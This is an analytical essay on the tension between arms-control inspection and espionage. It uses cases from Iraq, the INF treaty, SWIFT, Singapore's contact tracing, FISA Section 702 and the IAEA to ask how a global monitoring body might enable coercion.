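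Now let B open up, with *a* = 2 and τ short for τ_o.

- Transparency: 0.81 + 1.89τ ≥ 1.435 + 0.54τ, so τ must be at least 0.463.
- Security: 8.735 + 1.8τ ≤ 10, so τ can be at most 0.703.

A deal is possible when the chance of detection, τ, is between about 0.46 and 0.70. Suppose τ is 0.6. A could get 4.5 + 1.2 = 5.7 by attacking, so the deal must give A at least that much, which leaves up to 4.3 for B. Cheating in secret would be worth about 4.1 to B, as would expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and both are less than the 4.3 B could get by complying.

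With *a* = 5, the same steps give 0.81 + 1.89τ ≥ 1.435 + 1.35τ, which requires τ to be at least 1.16. This is impossible because τ is a probability. The security condition, 8.735 + 4.5τ ≤ 10, fails when τ is above 0.28. No level of openness allows a deal, although both states would gain from one. The range of τ that satisfies both conditions disappears when *a* reaches about 2.64.

If inspections revealed nothing of military use, *a* would be zero and any detection chance above 0.33 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this: without the trade-off, some deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off militarily than with no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In their model, fear of cheating blocks an agreement only when the monitoring needed to address it is itself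 dangerous.

The proof assumes there are no false alarms, which is more realistic when monitoring a missile factory than when monitoring eight billion people. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency had the right to enter any site and question anyone at any time. A UN review led by Amorim (1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*) found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles of banned range and had supervised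 or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. Yet Iraq kept obstructing inspections, and many American officials took this as proof that it had weapons to hide. After the invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had none and had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because inspections could also have exposed information that threatened the regime's security. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The security office that concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal safety. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials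 discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

The Iraqis had good reason to worry about espionage. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from the security services. It gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the material on disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information gained through UNSCOM's work had helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime, which meant that monitoring one could expose the other.

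A second operation had nothing to do with disarmament. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi installations. The antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. UN officials denied knowing about it. A US spokesman quoted by CBS News would not discuss that allegation, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Officials had already acknowledged gaining valuable information as a by-product.

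Coe and Vaynman also make the more doubtful claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, returned to Iraq before the invasion. Its leader, Hans Blix, said in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, that Iraq never denied his inspectors access. The United States invaded anyway. Blix also speculated that Iraq's earlier behavior had other motives, including national pride and a wish to keep others guessing about its weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for a popular version of the second motive, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. There is good support for their narrower claim that inspections gave a hostile government military information, as the Iraqi leadership expected.

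### Warships and aircraft between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, guns and total tonnage of big ships but provided for no inspections. Inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of one "from one source or another."

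Aircraft were harder to count, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Soldiers were also hard to count, because conscription gave a country a large reserve of them who looked like civilians. Limits on these forces would have required inspectors. The Allies had already shown that inspection could work by supervising German disarmament after 1919 closely enough to satisfy even the French, who insisted on inspections for any wider agreement.

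Britain refused inspections because its stocks of some war materials were so low that it was safe only if nobody knew. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard." He and his colleagues also worried that inspections would show France, an ally Britain had guaranteed against German attack in the Treaty of Locarno, how little the guarantee was worth. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

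Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the records they examined for the rival explanation that governments wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. The naval treaties restrained shipbuilding for over a decade, but they collapsed despite good monitoring when Germany and Japan no longer wanted them.

### The Cold War

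American and Soviet officials recognized the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. It then tried to work out which side would gain more from the "collateral" information. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal acknowledged the same trade-off.

The trade-off also complicated talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a complete ban required some visits to suspicious sites. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two countries disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

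Coe and Vaynman, among others, credit satellites for the success of SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic weapons, after the missile freeze talks of 1964 had failed. Satellites could reliably detect launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best example of an open deal. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites alone were not enough to monitor them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," and the Soviets refused. As a treaty came closer, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

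The solution was to limit what inspectors could see. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the plant's exit that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving but learn little else about it. The Soviets still watched the device closely, and later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than agreed.

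Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much inspections could harm them. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that the army was protecting its reputation more than the country's security.

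The theory is hard to test because much of the evidence for how severe the trade-off was comes from what officials said while deciding whether to sign. A government that wants a treaty for other reasons, as Mikhail Gorbachev's may have, is likely to find the risks of inspection acceptable.

The 1987 solution might not work in Bostrom's "safe first strike" world either. The United States accepted that the Soviets could hide some violations, but in that world accepting this would be too dangerous. Inspectors would need to see more, yet an attacker could use a list of missile locations to plan a first strike. In the model's terms, the minimum level of openness would rise and the maximum would fall.

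Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending in a dataset on national military capabilities. This is the share of world spending that occurred in rivalries where the trade-off sometimes arose, not the share that the trade-off caused. Their evidence cannot show how much of that spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

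### When better sensors make agreement harder

Some new sensors clearly help. A satellite can photograph a missile base whether or not the owner has signed a treaty, so using the pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. In the worked case, if A could detect one failed attempt in three from outside, a closed deal would be barely possible and B would not have to let anyone in. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, therefore expects small, cheap satellites to make agreements more likely.

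She is less hopeful about tools that need the other side's consent. These depend largely on "demonstrable control," the ability to restrict a device to the agreed information and prove that one has done so. A mounted camera with a fixed view and resolution does well by this standard. A human inspector does worse, because the hosts can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't control what the inspector remembers. A drone can change course to look at something else, and proving that it won't could mean revealing secret technology. Even piloted flights caused trouble under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members photograph each other's territory from the air. Before the United States withdrew in 2020, critics of the treaty claimed that Russia was using it to gather intelligence on American infrastructure.

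Of the technologies Vaynman examines, AI analysis is the hardest to show is under control. A government used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but if software can combine one dull detail with thousands of others, the government can no longer be sure that any detail is harmless. The inspecting state could try to reassure the government by explaining the software, but that might reveal the inspecting state's own military secrets, and the people who built a neural network may not fully understand what it can infer. AI can also produce fake images that help a cheater hide, so inspectors need more access to be as confident as before. Vaynman expects AI to help states that monitor from outside, but on balance to make agreements less likely.

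In the worked case, a better inspection tool can make a deal impossible. Suppose new software makes each visit 50 percent more likely to detect cheating, but also two and a half times as revealing about everything else. Then *a* rises from 2 to about 3.3, which exceeds the limit of 2.64, so B can no longer safely admit the inspectors.

Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks the problem could make itself worse. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every AI training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Even summary records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of computing power is. Each government would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from stored data.

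An inspected country that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. The other country then becomes less certain that the inspected country is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI analysis worsens the problem because it lets inspectors infer more, which gives the inspected country more reason to withhold data.

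Daley's precedent for the domestic part of this loop is a dispute over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable.

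No AI agreement of this kind exists, so nobody has observed the whole loop in operation. It can also run in reverse, as it did in the missile talks of 1986 and 1987, when the Americans asked for less access and the Soviets became more willing to grant it. Daley's scenario assumes that both governments value early warning more than secrecy. He concedes that if a large lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have little reason to take part. Other countries would most want inspections in that same situation.

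### When the inspector is a world body

A neutral inspector could reassure A by reporting only whether B had complied. Coe and Vaynman agree that in principle this would avoid the trade-off entirely, provided that both sides trust the inspector. But A might fear that the inspector would suppress evidence of cheating, and B might fear that A would infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM.

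An imperfect inspector could still make a deal possible. In the worked case with *a* = 5, no deal is possible if A does the inspecting. If a neutral body did it and half of the collateral information consistently leaked to A, the effective value of *a* would be 2.5, and a deal would be possible for τ between about 0.51 and 0.56. A 50% chance that A has completely penetrated the body is more dangerous, although the average leak is the same, because if A has succeeded, it has the full advantage and would rather attack.

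Coe and Vaynman's model has only two players, one of which is the monitor, so it does not cover a body that watched every state, as Bostrom's proposal requires. But the collateral information such a body collected would still have military value, and whoever controlled the body or placed staff in it would gain the advantage. This conclusion extends Coe and Vaynman's argument, and their model does not prove it.

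If the extension is right, a world body could be more dangerous than a rival's inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each superpower learned something about the other, so the gains partly offset each other. A world body would learn about everyone, while its members might learn very little about it or about one another. Anyone with access to all its files would know where each leader slept, which armies had empty stockpiles, and which alliances depended on promises their members could not keep.

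Staffing rules give some protection. UNSCOM had relied mainly on experts whom national governments lent and paid. In its plan for UNMOVIC, the United Nations (2000) proposed to employ most of the staff itself and forbid them to take instructions from any government. The Acronym Institute reported that the UN review panel had also recommended a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, in which inspectors would receive information but not give any back. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that inspectors sometimes have to share what they find, for example when they ask a supplier country about suspicious equipment. Staffing rules also cannot prevent a government from using a secret agent or hiding an antenna inside a video relay. The countries that supply the most advanced equipment will have the best chance of hiding something in it.

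A world body might also take away the right to refuse. In the model, B can shut the inspectors out whenever it likes, so a deal lasts only if it is reasonably safe for B. That right keeps agreements rare, but it also protects the inspected state. Bostrom's proposal would remove it, because one state that stayed closed could endanger everyone else. Monitoring could then go ahead however severe the trade-off, and the inspected states would have to bear the risk.

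The value of the information would depend on whether its holder could act on it. American eavesdropping threatened Saddam because the United States also had the aircraft and missiles to hit what it found. The same recordings would have been nearly useless to a small country that couldn't act on them. A world body with no forces of its own would be in a similar position, unless a powerful member was reading its files.

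## How existing monitoring systems have been put to other uses

Scope expansion is the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. It isn't always abuse, since a legislature may approve the new purpose and the public may welcome it. But it could turn a system for preventing mass destruction into a system of political control that nobody openly proposed. American intelligence services reportedly had to hide antennas in someone else's equipment to spy on Iraq through the UN's inspectors. Finding a new use for information is much easier for an operator that already holds it.

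The most basic reason people put existing monitoring systems to other uses is that a new use only has to be worth the cost of another search, rather than the cost of building the system. Suppose a database costs $1 billion to build and ten cents to search. Nobody would build it to collect unpaid $50 parking fines, but once somebody has built it for another reason, searching it for people who owe fines costs far less than the fines would bring in.

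Emergencies, secrecy and the need for funding or legal renewal add to the pressure to put monitoring systems to new uses. An emergency weakens legal and political objections to a new use, which may then outlast the emergency. Secrecy delays the remaining objections, because people cannot oppose a use they don't know about. Whoever funds a system or periodically renews its legal authority is well placed to ask for additional uses.

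### Bank messages and the US Treasury

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages that banks send each other when they move money. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a competing system owned by a single New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

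Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) uses SWIFT to show how governments can exploit networks that businesses built for convenience. Most participants in such a network find it cheapest to connect through the same few hubs, and once everyone uses a hub, it is hard for any one participant to leave. A state with legal or physical control over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect." It may also be able to cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect." Both also require suitable domestic institutions, such as laws that let officials compel the hub's owner to cooperate.

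In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that governments should ask the banks. It resisted such pressure for much of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded it could legally subpoena the records to look for terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a duplicate set in a data center in Virginia, which made refusal especially hard.

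The Treasury's program stayed secret until the New York Times exposed it in June 2006. European politicians objected on civil-liberties grounds, and the US government sent senior officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, to defend it. The European Commission later judged the program an important and efficient tool against terrorism. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the program, as long as the Americans shared what they found.

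Europe won some limits on the US Treasury's access to SWIFT messages. SWIFT moved messages sent within Europe out of its US storage, and a 2010 agreement restricted the Treasury's searches to terrorism and its financing. The agreement also required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request for data. In 2011 Europol's data-protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to check properly, but that Europol had approved them all.

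In 2012 SWIFT also became a tool for enforcing sanctions on Iran. An American pressure group argued that Iran was using the network to finance its nuclear program, and a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented." Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

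In 2018 the United States left that deal and threatened to restore the restrictions. The EU, where SWIFT has its headquarters, objected, but SWIFT cut off major Iranian institutions anyway, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. Within 26 years of refusing to show its records to investigators, SWIFT had helped enforce US foreign policy.

The ability to spy through a network (the panopticon effect) does not always come with the ability to cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Much of the internet's traffic passes through American companies and cables, and American intelligence agencies exploited this for surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called it "a home game for us." But Farrell and Newman note that Washington mostly did not try to cut other countries off, because it thought an open internet served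 its interests and it had few legal tools to make technology companies comply.

Farrell and Newman call their two histories a "plausibility probe," and two cases centered on one superpower can't show how often hubs become weapons. But the cases do suggest a practical risk for monitoring. SWIFT became a surveillance tool although its founders only wanted to send payment messages. A world registry of AI chips or DNA orders would be a hub by design, and the country that housed its servers might gain the kind of leverage that the US Treasury got from SWIFT's data center in Virginia.

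### Singapore's contact-tracing promise

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone infected with Covid-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens, used Bluetooth to record which other devices were nearby. The records were encrypted, stayed on the device for 25 days, and went to the health authorities only if the user was part of a contact-tracing investigation. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were "purely for contact tracing. Period."

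On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. A junior home affairs minister said yes, because the Criminal Procedure Code let the police demand any data they needed. By then about 78 percent of residents had joined TraceTogether, and the government had announced plans to require it for entry to many public places. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise. The police had already used this power to get TraceTogether data once, in a murder case.

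The police already had a general power to demand information, and that power covered the new database because nobody had written an exception. No one had to change the law or tamper with the app. The case is useful to anyone drafting a charter for a monitoring body because it shows that even a sincere statement of purpose doesn't bind other agencies that have the legal power to obtain the same data.

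Parliament soon narrowed police use of the data but did not end it. A law passed in February 2021 allowed such use only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for misuse. When the government shut the system down in 2023, it said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records from the murder case.

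Singapore also shows why people who support using a monitoring system for new purposes are often persuasive. Refusing to search a database that might identify a murderer is hard to defend to the victim's family. The harm from searching it is harder to see, since it is mostly that people trust the next promise a little less and perhaps leave their phones at home in the next epidemic.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

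Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies could not target Americans, but they inevitably collected messages between the targets and Americans. Analysts could search the collection by an American's name, telephone number or email address.

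The government's case for allowing such searches without a warrant is similar to the parking-fine argument, in that the data have already been collected. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that "queries do not result in any additional data being collected." It adds that a search can clear an innocent person who has the same name as a terrorist, or identify the victims of foreign hackers. Critics reply that these searches turn a program aimed at foreigners into one for reading Americans' communications.

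In April 2022, the secret court that supervises the Section 702 surveillance program issued an opinion on the FBI's searches of the program's data. The government released the opinion in May 2023 with many redactions. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that the FBI had made up to 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people involved in the 2020 racial justice protests and suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol.

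An FBI analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst's reason was that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard for a search. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) describes a second court opinion, which reported improper searches for a US senator, a state senator, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a local police chief.

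These opinions contain no evidence of a plot against the protesters or the donors. In at least one set of improper searches, nobody saw any raw communications. The donor search is still worrying because the rules then in force did not stop an official with a plausible security rationale from looking up thousands of supporters of one political campaign.

FBI officials said the violations came before a series of reforms that began in the summer of 2021, according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence for information* (2023). The number of searches then fell sharply, according to figures from the news site The Record for 2021 and 2022 and from ODNI for later years.

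| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | The FBI began its reforms |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The reforms continued |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The government released the court's opinions |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress wrote stricter rules into law |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The first full year under the new law |

These numbers are only a rough measure of intrusion. One person may account for several search terms, and if a batch includes a single American, the FBI counts every term in the batch. More than half of the 2021 total came from efforts to find victims of foreign hackers. Still, counting rules alone can't easily explain the 87 percent fall between 2023 and 2025.

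The 2024 law requires FBI staff to record a reason for each search and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. It also forbids most searches that look only for evidence of ordinary crime. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government summary, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the FBI searches that the Justice Department reviewed. If that rate held for all 7,413 terms, searches for about 80 of them would have broken the rules. ODNI also reports that from 2023 through 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data, apart from those involving national security.

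The current dispute is over whether all the searches are being counted. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents narrow a set of results to particular people, including Americans. The FBI did not record this as a search. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that the reported decline in searches for 2024 therefore rests on incomplete data, and that the true number may be impossible to recover.

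The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, gives a milder account, in which the tool was a dropdown menu for narrowing existing results and officials did not at first consider this a separate search. Once the Justice Department decided that it was, the FBI began recording and restricting the tool's use. But the Brennan Center cites press reports that a court found similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA in a March 2026 opinion that is still classified. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools.

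Both accounts could be right, one about the motives and the other about the effect. A designer may add a menu for convenience, without meaning to evade anything, and the menu may still hide thousands of searches from auditors. An audit rule covers whatever the agency defines as a search, so its engineers can change how much auditors see without anyone amending the rule.

Congress has also expanded the program's official purposes. The 2024 law added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first application to collect for this purpose because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center expert, testified that the court expected the change to bring in more of Americans' communications.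 She added that the law permits searches, without any suspicion, on foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

Congress had kept one strong safeguard on Section 702 of FISA, an expiration date. The authority lapsed automatically on June 12, 2026, when lawmakers failed to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). But existing court orders let the agencies continue collection until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

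The statute lapsed partly because of a change in who would be in charge. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official whom Sledge calls a loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Legislators rejected the same powers they had accepted under earlier officials, which is the turnkey problem that Bostrom borrowed from Sanchez.

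Lawmakers may not refuse to renew Section 702 for long. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that a Republican senator plans to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702." A sunset clause gives opponents a chance to demand changes, but an agency's supporters can also organize around the deadline.

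### Does surveillance keep rulers in power?

Officials in these cases found new uses for data, but that doesn't establish whether those uses would help a ruler stay in power. The best evidence on that question comes from dictatorships.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines the Stasi, the East German secret police. The Stasi had about 189,000 unofficial informers by 1989, or roughly one for every 85 people. It recruited far more heavily in some districts than in others, so the paper compares otherwise similar neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Decades after the Stasi was abolished, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

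The border comparison makes it less likely that the Stasi simply recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful or poor. But the study measures how surveillance harmed the people who lived under it, and only indirectly how it helped the government. People who don't trust their neighbors will find it hard to organize a protest with them, but East Germans did so in 1989, and the regime fell while its informers were still in place.

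In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman come closer to measuring the benefit to rulers. They combined Chinese government purchasing contracts with data on thousands of episodes of local unrest during the 2010s. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no other obvious connection with police purchases. Weather that normally favored protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

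They also found that firms that won these contracts produced about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. This suggests a loop in which unrest leads governments to buy surveillance, the purchases help the industry improve, and the improved products make later unrest easier to suppress.

The unrest data come largely from news reports, so some of the apparent calm could reflect better censorship. The study also measures local protests rather than the survival of the national regime, which faced no serious challenge in those years. Together, the two studies suggest that surveillance can make collective opposition harder, which would help an operator who already wanted to stay in power, but it has not always been enough. The Stasi also depended on a huge staff, any of whom might have stopped cooperating, and AI could remove that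 dependence.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the best counterexample to the idea that global monitoring leads to centralized control. It has inspected nuclear facilities around the world for more than six decades without coming to rule the countries it inspects.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards work. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared facilities, measure the material, check the layout and install surveillance equipment to make sure nobody diverts anything to a weapon. To look for secret facilities, the agency analyzes its own limited information and relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have the spies and satellites it lacks.

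Nuclear inspections have expanded from research reactors alone to all the nuclear facilities in a state. In the 1970s and 1980s, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments negotiated an Additional Protocol that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure where this stronger system has been in force.

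This growth differs from what happened to SWIFT and Section 702. The agency looks in more places but still for the same thing, and the Additional Protocol applies only in states that have accepted it. The inspectors' findings haven't become a tool for catching tax evaders or tracking opposition parties.

An inventory of enriched uranium has few other uses, probably in part because its subject is narrow. It contains little about private life, so there are hardly any easy further searches to tempt a police force. It still contains some incidental information, so it differs from other monitoring systems only in degree.

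Nuclear inspections also depend on the consent of the inspected state. A state can object to a particular inspector, and it can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Governments could therefore shut out the International Atomic Energy Agency if it began using its access for other purposes. An American whose messages are collected under Section 702 has no similar option.

The agency also has no way to punish anyone. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that its 35-member Board of Governors can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions or authorize force. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the board seats, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Director General needs the support of two-thirds of the board and the approval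 of the General Conference. A Director General seeking more power would therefore have to win over many governments, and would still have no police force to command.

It is difficult to tell which of these features matters most, because the IAEA has all of them. I can only guess, but the lack of an enforcement arm seems the most important. A body with narrow data and its own bombers could coerce a state over nuclear matters alone, and might then be able to force it to accept broader inspections.

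The same features limit what safeguards can prevent. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. The world survived that failure because a few North Korean bombs could not destroy civilization. In Bostrom's vulnerable world, a single such failure might destroy it.

### Disputes over the agency's independence

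The IAEA is weak, but it is still subject to power politics. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget, and because the agency relies on intelligence tips, the countries with the best spies influence where it looks. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, an American diplomat described the incoming Director General, Yukiya Amano, as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions.

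His predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had been much less obliging. In early 2003 he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. This contradicted Washington's case for war, but the invasion went ahead. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that American officials had been listening to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material that might help them remove him. He still won a third term.

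The longest-running dispute has been over Iran's nuclear program. Wasil and colleagues recount how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, and years of sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal. According to the agency's reports, Iran was still complying when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which the agency had no power to prevent.

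On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation with it. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel had its own intelligence and might well have attacked without the board's finding. Even so, an inspected state had reason to think that a neutral body's conclusions could help its enemies justify a war.

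Some states have gained from the agency's work because its findings can legitimize sanctions or the use of force, but the agency itself has not acquired power over states.

### From national agencies to a world body

SWIFT, TraceTogether and Section 702 are well known because their use for other purposes was discovered. These cases show that monitoring systems can be put to other uses in countries with working courts and legislatures, but not how often this happens. Systems that kept to their original purpose attract little attention, as do systems whose misuse is still secret.

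The corrections all depended on institutions outside the system's operator. A newspaper exposed the Treasury's program, a member of parliament asked about TraceTogether, and a court and Justice Department auditors documented the FBI's searches. A world body would have no such institutions above it unless its founders created them. If it also had power over national courts and newspapers, they would be less useful as checks on it.

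A world body might be safer in one respect, because its members would include rivals with strong reasons to expose each other's abuses, whereas the FBI and its Justice Department auditors belong to the same government. That protection would be weaker if the members learned only what the body's staff chose to tell them, or if they all wanted to abuse the system in the same way. Many governments, for example, would welcome help tracking their own dissidents.

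The relevance of the IAEA's record depends on what the new body would monitor. A registry of large AI data centers would resemble nuclear safeguards, since it would count specialized equipment at a limited number of sites and could leave enforcement to others. A system that recorded what eight billion people said and did would have much more in common with Section 702 surveillance. Its archive would be useful for almost any purpose, and the people recorded in it could not withdraw their consent.

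## From the power to observe to the power to compel

A government could know what everyone on Earth was doing and still be unable to make them obey. Information gives its holder a decisive advantage only if rivals lack the same information, the monitoring covers their armed forces and leaders, the holder can act on what it sees, and rivals cannot respond in time. A monitoring body that only reports its findings will usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, but one that also polices could meet all four, and its founders might have to design it to do so.

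### What a decisive advantage requires

Exclusive information matters mainly because it allows surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites, so neither could use its pictures of missile bases to dictate to the other. If a reporting body sent the same findings to every member, no member would gain an advantage over the others, though all would gain one over countries outside the body. A member would gain an advantage over the others if it alone could read the raw files. A body with its own police depends less on secrecy, since its officers can arrest people who have the same information they do.

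How much a monitoring body observes depends more on the threat it addresses than on its powers. A registry of AI chips contains nothing about where submarines are or where a president sleeps. An institution meant to prevent first strikes would need to know where every missile was, even if it could only report and had no power to police.

Policing and reporting bodies differ most in their ability to act, because only a policing body has its own forces. But a reporting body can still help a member with an air force take action, as UNSCOM's work in Iraq reportedly helped the United States.

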